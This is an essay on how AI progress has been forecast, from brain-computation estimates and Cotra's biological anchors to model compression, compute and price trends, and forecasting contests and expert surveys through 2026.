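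Daniel Hillis, who had co-founded Thinking Machines, argued in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior* that people seem to store no more than a few bits per second in long-term memory. An intelligent machine might therefore need only about a billion bits of acquired knowledge, give or take a factor of 100. He guessed that it would have to consult much of this knowledge several times a second, which would require access to about 100 billion bits per second, a rate that a Connection Machine could already reach.

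Hillis's estimate implied that his company was already selling hardware fast enough for human-level intelligence, while Waltz thought the same machine was twenty million times too slow. Hillis counted access to memory and Waltz counted the calculations that neurons perform, but nobody knew which measure mattered. A factor of twenty million is about 24 halvings, or nearly half a century at two years each, so an error of that size matters even when computing power grows exponentially.

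Waltz thought the hardware would be the easiest part of building human-level AI. Understanding the mind, collecting the knowledge and writing the software would probably take until "well beyond 2017". Even then, the machine might need 20 years of education, like a person, and researchers would probably have to repeat the experiment. He correctly expected machines to learn most of what they know, because programmers could not write it all by hand. But he thought it very unlikely that a whole mind could organise itself from a large, randomly connected network. Language models start from random settings within a structure that engineers design, and have learned far more in months of training than he thought possible with such methods.

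### Moravec's dates

After his failed forecast of 1976, Moravec based his estimates on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He kept his earlier figures of a million points and ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or movement at one point, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he compared the number of neurons in the retina and the brain and estimated 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain. He based his forecast of a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030 on that figure.

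In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared volumes instead. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which raised his estimate to 100 trillion. He now expected a $1,000 computer to reach it before 2030. He preferred volume because neurons differ in size, and a large one with many connections may do the work of dozens of small ones. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, doubted that something as flat and specialised as the retina could represent the rest of the brain. He counted the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex and got a figure 100 times higher. Moravec replied that such counts measure the brain's internal activity rather than how much useful computation it produces.

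Moravec also found support in chess. He rated Deep Blue's special chips as equal to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. Hippke's later experiment undermines this argument, because if Stockfish can match Kasparov at 68 MIPS, the same reasoning puts Kasparov's efficiency at about one in 1.5 million. The comparison depends on how good the chess program is, so it is weak evidence about the brain.

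His hardware forecasts have done much better, as a comparison with the prices of graphics cards shows:

| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Expected date | When graphics cards offered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz, 1988 | 10¹⁸ | $20 million | 2012 | about 2020 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 2020–2030 | by 2009 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | before 2030 | 2020, with low-precision arithmetic |

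At 2009 prices, graphics cards with a total speed of 10 trillion operations per second cost about $2,500. In 1998 Moravec wrote that computer performance seemed to be doubling every year. At that rate, a $1,000 computer would have reached his target around 2016, but he allowed until 2030. With standard-precision arithmetic, $1,000 bought about 43 trillion operations per second in 2020 and about 52 trillion in 2025, so the trend had slowed sharply by then. The table covers only the cards, not the rest of the computer, and uses their maximum speed. Moravec also thought a brain-equivalent machine would need 100 terabytes of memory. A $2,000 card of 2025 had 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 as much.

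A forecaster also has to decide how much someone would pay for the computer. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* compared the brain with the best machine of the late 1990s, which could do 1.5 trillion operations per second. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so he forecast when a $1,000 computer could do it. The price would have to halve about 14 times to fall from $20 million to $1,000. AI companies eventually proved him wrong by spending far more than $20 million on a single model, because they could sell copies of it to millions of customers.

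Moravec believed that the right programs would follow the hardware fairly soon. At 10 MIPS, he wrote, programs could read printed text using people's descriptions of letter shapes, while at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. His predictions of what machines would do and when were less accurate. In 1991 he expected robots that could cook meals and clean bathrooms between 2000 and 2010, and robots with human-like reasoning between 2030 and 2040. The household robots needed a computer that could perform a billion operations per second. Such computers were cheap by the early 2000s, but nobody sold a robot of this kind in that decade. Programs that could hold a conversation on almost any subject arrived before a robot that could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

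A machine as fast as a brain is also too slow to train a modern AI system. Training GPT-3 required about 10²³ operations, which would take more than 300 years at Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain's speed and about 30 years at his 1998 figure. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998, when he suggested that manufacturers might train programs on computers 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in their robots and then copy the results. A computer 1,000 times as fast as his 1998 figure for the brain could train GPT-3 in about 12 days.

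### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made training the main part of the calculation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably have to be about as capable as a person, although it is defined by its effects rather than its abilities.

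Her central estimate was that such a system would perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second when running, ten times her figure for the brain. From the design of existing neural networks she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. She then calculated the computation needed for training:

training operations = F × H × KP^α

*F* is the number of operations per second of the system's experience. *H*, the horizon, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the system did well. *P* is the number of parameters. *KP*^α is the number of examples, where *K* and α come from experiments on how much more training larger networks need.

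Her typical results ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, the lower figure corresponds to about 30 million years of experience. Almost all of the range comes from *H*. A system that guesses the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that plans a business may get none for years. Cotra thought values of *H* from one second to several years were plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She expected short horizons to suffice for much useful work, including customer service and routine programming. But human abilities might depend on longer ones, since natural selection depends on how well an animal does over years of its life.

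She also estimated the training requirement from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI, she put 90 percent of her probability on these biological anchors and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

Finally, she projected how much companies would spend, how quickly computing would become cheaper and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that the model put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, called it the most informative forecast he knew of, though he said its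 many assumptions made it less reliable.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the method is a trick that never works, even with better estimates of the brain. The essay consists mostly of imaginary conversations, the first with Moravec in 1988, who predicts human-like AI for around 2010. The computing power for that forecast arrived on time. Moravec reported that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. But nobody had a program that would have given these computers human-level intelligence.

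Yudkowsky argued that the computation a task needs depends on the method, and that engineers do not use the brain's method or evolution's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. If researchers don't yet know how to build the machine, they can't know how much computation it will need. They may also find a method that needs much less computation before computers are powerful enough to run the old one. An estimate based on computing power therefore gives, at best, a rough latest date. He added that people have almost never predicted the date of a major invention more than about two years ahead.

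He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he based this on his own view of the field rather than on her method, which he claimed revealed almost nothing. Cotra had already considered that transformative AI might come from some other approach, and believed her estimate could still be a useful median.

A bad forecast of this kind could have practical effects. The later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* alleged that mistaken timelines had guided the funding decisions of Open Philanthropy and its allies.

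### Revisions up to 2026

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2052 to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, and got a median of 2043. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reported that most current forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He traced most of the error to algorithmic progress, using a comparison by John Crox of the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data and projections:

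| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Gain from better algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| The two multiplied | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

If human-level AI needs a trillion times more effective computation than was available in 2020, reaching that level would take 22 years at the old growth rate and 12 at the new one. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the two rates, measured logarithmically. Cotra had written that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. She chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder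 to improve methods for transformative AI than for a narrow, well-defined test.

Some readers had spotted the problem. Alexander credits Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research with predicting faster algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn also warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

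Alexander argued that Cotra's approach had nevertheless worked fairly well. Companies had built the huge data centres she expected, and AI had improved mostly through more computation and gradual refinement of existing methods. The completely new approach that Yudkowsky thought might make her calculation obsolete had not appeared. But Yudkowsky had expected AI to arrive sooner whether it came from existing methods or new ones, and his timing was closer than hers.

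*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) disputes this, arguing that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, since the errors partly cancel, but not when one of the guesses has no connection to the answer. Most of the computation in Cotra's evolutionary estimate came from nematode worms, which probably have little to do with how human intelligence evolved. Alexander had replied to such complaints that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, so removing both barely changed the result. But the result staying about the same is not evidence that the remaining anchors are right.

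The same post describes a change in method that Cotra's calculation left out. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do more computation while answering a question, as well as by training them for longer. By the post's estimate, OpenAI used at most about ten times as much computation to train GPT-5 as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this change too small to matter in a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. One reader of the post similarly argued that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person.

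The record partly supports both sides. The price trend was reliable enough for Moravec to forecast the hardware decades ahead, and Cotra's estimate of spending was also close. But none of these forecasters could use the price trend to predict the methods. Solomonoff gave a range of 50 years for his theory of problem solving, and Waltz said only that the software would not be ready by a certain date. Cotra did account for better methods, but she assumed they would improve at a steady yearly rate, and that rate was her least accurate estimate.

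Newer versions of the model have the same problem. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030 for human-level AI. But Anson Ho's range for the yearly gain from better methods and data runs from twofold to fiftyfold. If computation also grows 3.6-fold a year, a trillionfold combined gain from 2020 takes 14 years at the low end of that range and about five at the high end. At the high end, human-level AI would have arrived in 2025, so either methods have not improved that fast or a trillionfold gain is not enough.

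## Does AI become smaller and cheaper once it works?

Better methods and data reduce the computation needed to train a model and let a smaller model do what used to take a larger one. This partly supports the idea that AI, like the computer, shrinks as it improves. But the shrinking begins only after some large system has achieved an ability. The first systems to achieve new abilities keep getting bigger, and the largest now draw as much electricity as a city.

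### The "densing law"

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how fast language models of a given ability are shrinking. They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores, divided by the number the model has. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

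To find the reference sizes, they trained six small models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters and worked out how prediction errors fall as models grow. They then used other models to relate those errors to scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Combining the two relationships let them estimate the model size that corresponds to a given score.

Among 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Meta's first Llama model, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best small models of 2024 reached about 3. The journal version, published in November 2025, covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the model needed for a given score becomes about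 eleven times smaller each year.

That rate is probably too fast for general ability. Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers tune their models to the standard tests or train them on similar questions, which makes a small model look denser than it is. Several of the researchers also work for ModelBest, a company that develops small models, including one of the densest in the study.

The model size needed for some abilities may not shrink at all. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models more than 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model has to have stored such a date because it can't work it out as it would the answer to a mathematics problem. If the densing law applied to such facts, models of the same size would have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found a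 gain of 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Earlier experiments that Li cites suggest a model can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore hold 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts, however well its developers trained it. A small model can look up missing facts on the web, but then it no longer works on its own.

### From GPT-4o to a laptop

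OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It ran in data centres, and the company did not disclose its size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, it scored 49 percent, and on MMLU-Pro, a broader test with up to ten possible answers, it scored 74. A table by Epoch AI shows how quickly smaller open-weight models reached those scores. The last column is a calculation of the memory each model needs if every parameter takes up four bits:

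| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | undisclosed | 49 | 74 | |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47 | 70 | 17 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 14B) | January 2025 | 15 billion | 48 | 74 | 7.5 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61 | 74 | 4.1 GB |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2 billion | 61 | 52 | 2.1 GB |

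Within a year, a model that fits on an ordinary laptop had matched GPT-4o on one test and beaten it on the other. The 4-billion-parameter model, which would fit on many phones, beat GPT-4o by 12 points on the science questions but trailed it by 22 on the broader test. It may have been too small to store enough general knowledge, as Li's results would suggest, or its training may have suited the science questions better.

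The laptop model also doesn't fully replace GPT-4o, which could handle images and speech as well as text. The laptop model handles only text, and it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it needs more computation per question than its size suggests.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B had brought GPT-4o's ability to phones after 23 months, with 450 times fewer parameters. His evidence is one test of short programming problems that had been public for years, and the factor of 450 depends on a guess about GPT-4o's size. Models running on phones had probably matched GPT-4o at some tasks by then, but this test is weak evidence that they matched it in general.

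Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and a model small enough for such a card scored 74 percent the following July. Epoch AI cautioned that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

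Open-weight models lag less behind closed models when their size isn't limited. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. However, many of these open-weight models are far too large to run on a home computer.

### Why the models shrink

DeepSeek made its 8-billion-parameter model by distillation, training it on reasoning written by a model with more than 600 billion parameters. Distillation does not always work well. Xiao and colleagues compared compressed models with their larger originals and found that only one compressed model had a higher density. They suspected that developers had not trained the others for long enough. Their study left out models with extra training in reasoning, so it doesn't cover cases like DeepSeek's.

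They attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training data. Meta trained its first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. This is far more text than a developer would use to get the best model from a fixed training budget. But a company pays for training once and for computation every time someone uses the model, so it can save money overall by training a small model for longer. The investment firm a16z lists this among the main reasons prices have fallen.

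Lower numerical precision shrinks a model without removing parameters. Developers have usually stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, but they can round it to eight or four bits, often with only a small loss of accuracy. At four bits, an 8.2-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 gigabytes instead of 16.4. It also runs faster, because a device has to read the whole model from memory for each token it produces. A phone whose memory delivers 60 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 15 tokens a second with the four-bit version and fewer than four with the original. In data centres, chips can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and the major laboratories now commonly use eight-bit numbers even for training.

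Better chips have contributed less than people might expect. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power that a fixed amount of money buys doubles every 2.1 years. By their figures, density grows roughly eight times as fast.

### What it costs to use a model

Companies usually charge for AI by the token. In December 2022 a million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20. By August 2024 a better model from Google cost $0.075, about 267 times less. This is a favourite example of falling prices, but the rate depends a great deal on what people measure:

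| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | tokens from models at least as good as GPT-3.5, 2022–2024 | about 29-fold |
| Epoch AI | tokens from models that reach a given test score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the whole cost of reaching a given test score, 2024–2025 | typically 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Du | tokens from models in the same part of the market | 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold |

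Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest price declines it found were all recent, and it was unsure they would last.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports lower figures, mainly because it counts how many tokens each model used. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a new model uses five times as many tokens to reach the same answer, the cost of the answer only halves. This measure is therefore more useful to someone who wants a task done.

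They also found that prices fell fastest for the most capable models, by about 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the weakest. A new ability may therefore get cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly once it is cheap. When they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can compete to offer, and removed the effect of cheaper chips, they found about a threefold yearly gain, which they credit to better algorithms. Some of the remaining fall probably came from companies cutting their profit margins, which they cannot do indefinitely.

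*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the lowest estimates. Du reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that prices halved only every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These slower rates seem to track what customers pay for a class of product, and a cheap model from 2026 is much better than one from 2023.

Customers have not necessarily spent less. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running new models on the same tests had stayed flat or risen, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. For some models, a single set of programming tests cost thousands of dollars.

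### The largest systems keep growing

Developers have used cheaper computing to build more capable systems and serve more people, but they have also spent far more money. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million. An H100 can do about 2 quadrillion eight-bit operations per second. Fifteen million of them match 300 million brains by Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's speed, but only 30,000 by Schwartz's.

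According to Epoch AI, the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity rose 2.6-fold over a year, according to a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights*. If that rate held, the total would have been close to 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Single sites have grown even faster. In August 2024 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, and Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since then. New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had the largest power capacity in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. The estimates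 for both sites can easily be wrong by 40 percent, so their order is uncertain. Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 first by computing power that month.

A KA10 processor drew about 10 kilowatts, so New Carlisle can draw as much power as 100,000 of them. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts in total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is several times what the power stations at Niagara can produce, and so more than in the old joke about an electronic brain that needed the whole of Niagara Falls.

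Moravec expected both trends in 1998, but he thought the computers used for training might be 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in robots. By June 2025 the largest data centre had the computing power of 300,000 H100 chips, each faster than any computer people carry around.

### The memory shortage of 2026

*Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) describes a rule of thumb for computer designers that a machine needs about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. AI chips have far less. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, about 1/25,000 of what the rule would require if each eight-bit operation counted as an instruction. Moravec allowed for exceptions such as video processors, but the speed at which chips can read from memory often limits how fast they run AI models. Epoch AI found that AI chips took more than 90 percent of the fastest type of memory made in 2025.

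Demand then spread to the ordinary memory in phones and computers. By late 2026, AI orders and long-term contracts tied up about half of memory manufacturers' capacity, according to a December forecast by the market research firm IDC, summarised in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). In the second quarter, average prices rose 47 percent for working memory and 63 percent for storage chips.

IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise 28.7 percent in 2026, to $586, and another 16.5 percent in 2027. Part of this increase comes from manufacturers dropping cheap models. IDC expected them to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It also expected the average price of a personal computer in the last quarter of 2026 to be 34.8 percent higher than a year earlier. *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch* (Kundu, 2026)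 reports that graphics cards and disk drives have become more expensive too. A machine for running AI at home therefore costs more than it did before.

Even so, AI of a fixed ability can keep getting cheaper. If the price of memory doubles, developers can offset this by halving the model's size, which takes about three and a half months at the rate Xiao and colleagues measured. This helps people who want to run a model on a device they already own, but it doesn't make a new phone cheaper.

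The shortage surprised forecasters. In November 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario had phone shipments falling 5.2 percent in 2026. IDC later revised the figure to 12.9 percent, then 13.9 and finally 14. In August 2026 it expected phone prices to rise about 7 percent in 2027, less than half the increase it forecast in December. It now doesn't expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and when new factories open that year, their output will go first to AI and servers.

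## Have recent forecasts of AI been too slow or too fast?

IDC's phone forecasts proved wrong within months, but forecasts about AI used to take decades to settle. Since 2021, researchers have run contests and surveys in which people predict how well AI will do on specific tests by fixed dates. Most of these forecasters have underestimated AI's progress. In the 2010s, several prominent people made the opposite mistake when they gave confident dates for driverless cars and the end of radiology as a profession.

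### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. For each June from 2022 to 2025, forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare systems. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

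When the forecasts were made, the best system solved 6.9 percent of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the result was about 68 percent. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) shows that both results lay far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters also slightly underestimated progress in interpreting short videos, but they overestimated progress in classifying images altered to fool the programs.

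Scores tend to rise slowly near zero and quickly in the middle of the range, so a forecaster who adds a few points a year will soon predict scores that are too low. The ratio of right to wrong answers adjusts for this, but the forecasts were far too low by that measure too. Forecasters expected the ratio on MATH to double, and it rose nearly fourteenfold.

The forecasters were partly unlucky, because Google published the 50.3 percent result on the day of the deadline. If it had waited another day, the best score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty they could express. Neither problem affected a second forecast, for which Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Its members could express any uncertainty they liked, and gave only about a 25 percent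 chance that the score would pass 50 percent by 2026.

Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022 and did much better. The best MATH score reached 69.6 percent in June 2023, slightly below his median, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that test. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranked the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about level with him, and the Hypermind forecasters last. He had previously thought AI experts were even worse than professional forecasters, but the experts who wrote down numbers in 2022 beat the professionals. He suspected the experts who volunteer forecasts know more than most, and that people think harder about a written forecast than about a casual remark.

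### The tournament of 2022

The experts Steinhardt judged had taken part in a larger tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. It brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting mostly political events. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

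| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results count for less than four separate surprises would, because they all came from the same improvement in language models. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong about all four. In the first round, superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the MATH score would pass 55 percent by 2024. Systems passed that score in about a year.

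The participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was at least thirty times too high.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a rule that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or events that were unlikely, and such a rule does well on those.

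### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of researchers ask about human-level AI directly, so nobody can score their main answers yet. They do show how expert opinion has moved:

| Survey | Number of replies | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

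Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, while the later surveys asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher standard than human-level AI in the sense used here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. Researchers in 2023 expected to wait 24 years, less than half the median wait in the 1972 poll.

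The 2047 date depends heavily on how the question was worded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. The first group's median was 2047 and the second's was 2116. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job, so a 69-year gap makes little sense. Researchers also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year matching a given probability.

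Each researcher gave only three combinations of year and probability, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls that affect the published date.

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and it could do so in 2022. They expected it to fold laundry and to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2022, but it had done neither as of 2023. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall, though that judgment averages some forecasts that were too slow with others that were too fast.

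### The mathematics of 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers again in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd also reports that OpenAI's system solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, and that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in November.

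A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since the summer of 2025 came closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6 percent a year, which made a success in the second year unlikely but not impossible. Todd, a writer on AI who took part in the panel, gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted such a result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

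The panel also underestimated progress on tests. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a best score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest section, the best score started at about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

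The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI to score 14 percent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53 percent.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of programming task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. In April and May 2026 the panel's experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Ajeya Cotra, who had built the biological anchors model, had also forecast a related METR measure in January 2026. By early March her forecast looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through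 2026* (2026).

Yet the panel's timelines remain long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. That date assumes such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and an even chance only in the late 2050s. The experts made these forecasts before the autumn's mathematical results.

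Wording has also caused trouble for the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first presented as the probability of the scenario. But the panelists could all be sure that 23 percent of their colleagues would choose that answer and still think the scenario had almost no chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after complaints, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

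### What the enthusiasts expected

Around the start of 2025 a newsletter called AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far more optimistic than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

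| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
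| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the starting figures were out of date. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7 percent. The organisers' revenue figure came partly from August 2024, and the true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19 billion.

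Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depended heavily on who made them. These enthusiasts correctly expected a score of 40 percent by the end of 2025. Most of the institute's panel expected less than 32 percent by the end of 2026, even though they had seen more recent results.

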